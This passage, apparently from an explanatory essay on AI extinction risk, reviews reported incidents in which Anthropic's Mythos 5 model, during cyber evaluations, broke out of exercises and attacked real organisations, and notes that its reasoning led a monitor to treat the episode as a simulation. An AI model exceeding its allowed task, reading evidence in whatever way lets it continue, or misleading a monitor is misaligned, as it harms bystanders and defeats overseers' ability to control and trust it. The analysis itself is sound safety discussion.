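Some commentators blamed the setup. Stan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". The security specialist Ross McKerchar had already argued in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that a similar attack by an OpenAI model was mainly a failure of containment, and that the same lessons applied to Anthropic's incidents. They have a point, because Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

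Poor isolation explains how the models got out, but it doesn't explain what they did next. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, had suggested the same explanation soon after the July disclosure.

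In a separate set of tests, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, so a configuration mistake cannot explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents support one part of the warnings, that a capable model may harm bystanders while pursuing a task somebody gave it. People who feared grey goo never had evidence like this. But in its four cases Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the exercise. AI takeover scenarios usually require all three. The models also lacked the public versions' safeguards. The discovery of StarLink maize in taco shells showed that a company could not contain its crop, but not that the crop was poisonous,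 and the break-ins are similarly limited as evidence of extinction risk.

Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access to investigate. Anthropic found that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, which is its least flattering finding and probably the most important one for the argument over testing. Two newer models did better in a simulated exercise, doing something severely harmful about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

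### Is the past any guide?

Four cases would be very little evidence even if the critics were right that all four warnings were false. If one in ten such warnings were true, four in a row would still be false about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). About thirty comparable warnings would all have to be false before a rate of one in ten looked unlikely, and it is hard to think of thirty technologies that serious researchers in the field said might kill everyone.

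Pessimists have another reason to distrust the record, which is that nobody would be left to write about a warning of human extinction that came true. Every such warning that anyone can look back on has therefore been wrong. Also, unlike AI, none of the earlier technologies, such as modified bacteria, could make plans. These arguments make history somewhat less reassuring, but they do not show that AI is dangerous, and the first would apply equally to any imagined cause of extinction.

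Optimists reject the frightening precedents instead. Bhide, in *The Boring Truth About AI*, thinks that experts are wrong to compare AI to nuclear weapons, and that it is more like telephones or vaccines, which developed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also resist the idea of a sudden takeover, though they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Slow change would give people time to correct mistakes, but Todd's scores are hard to reconcile with slow improvement in the technology itself.

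A better reason for optimism is that researchers can examine AI in ways that were impossible with a germ or a crop. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of other break-ins, and could return a model to the moment before it did something harmful and change its input. But this advantage depends on being able to trust what the models write. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole episode as a simulation.
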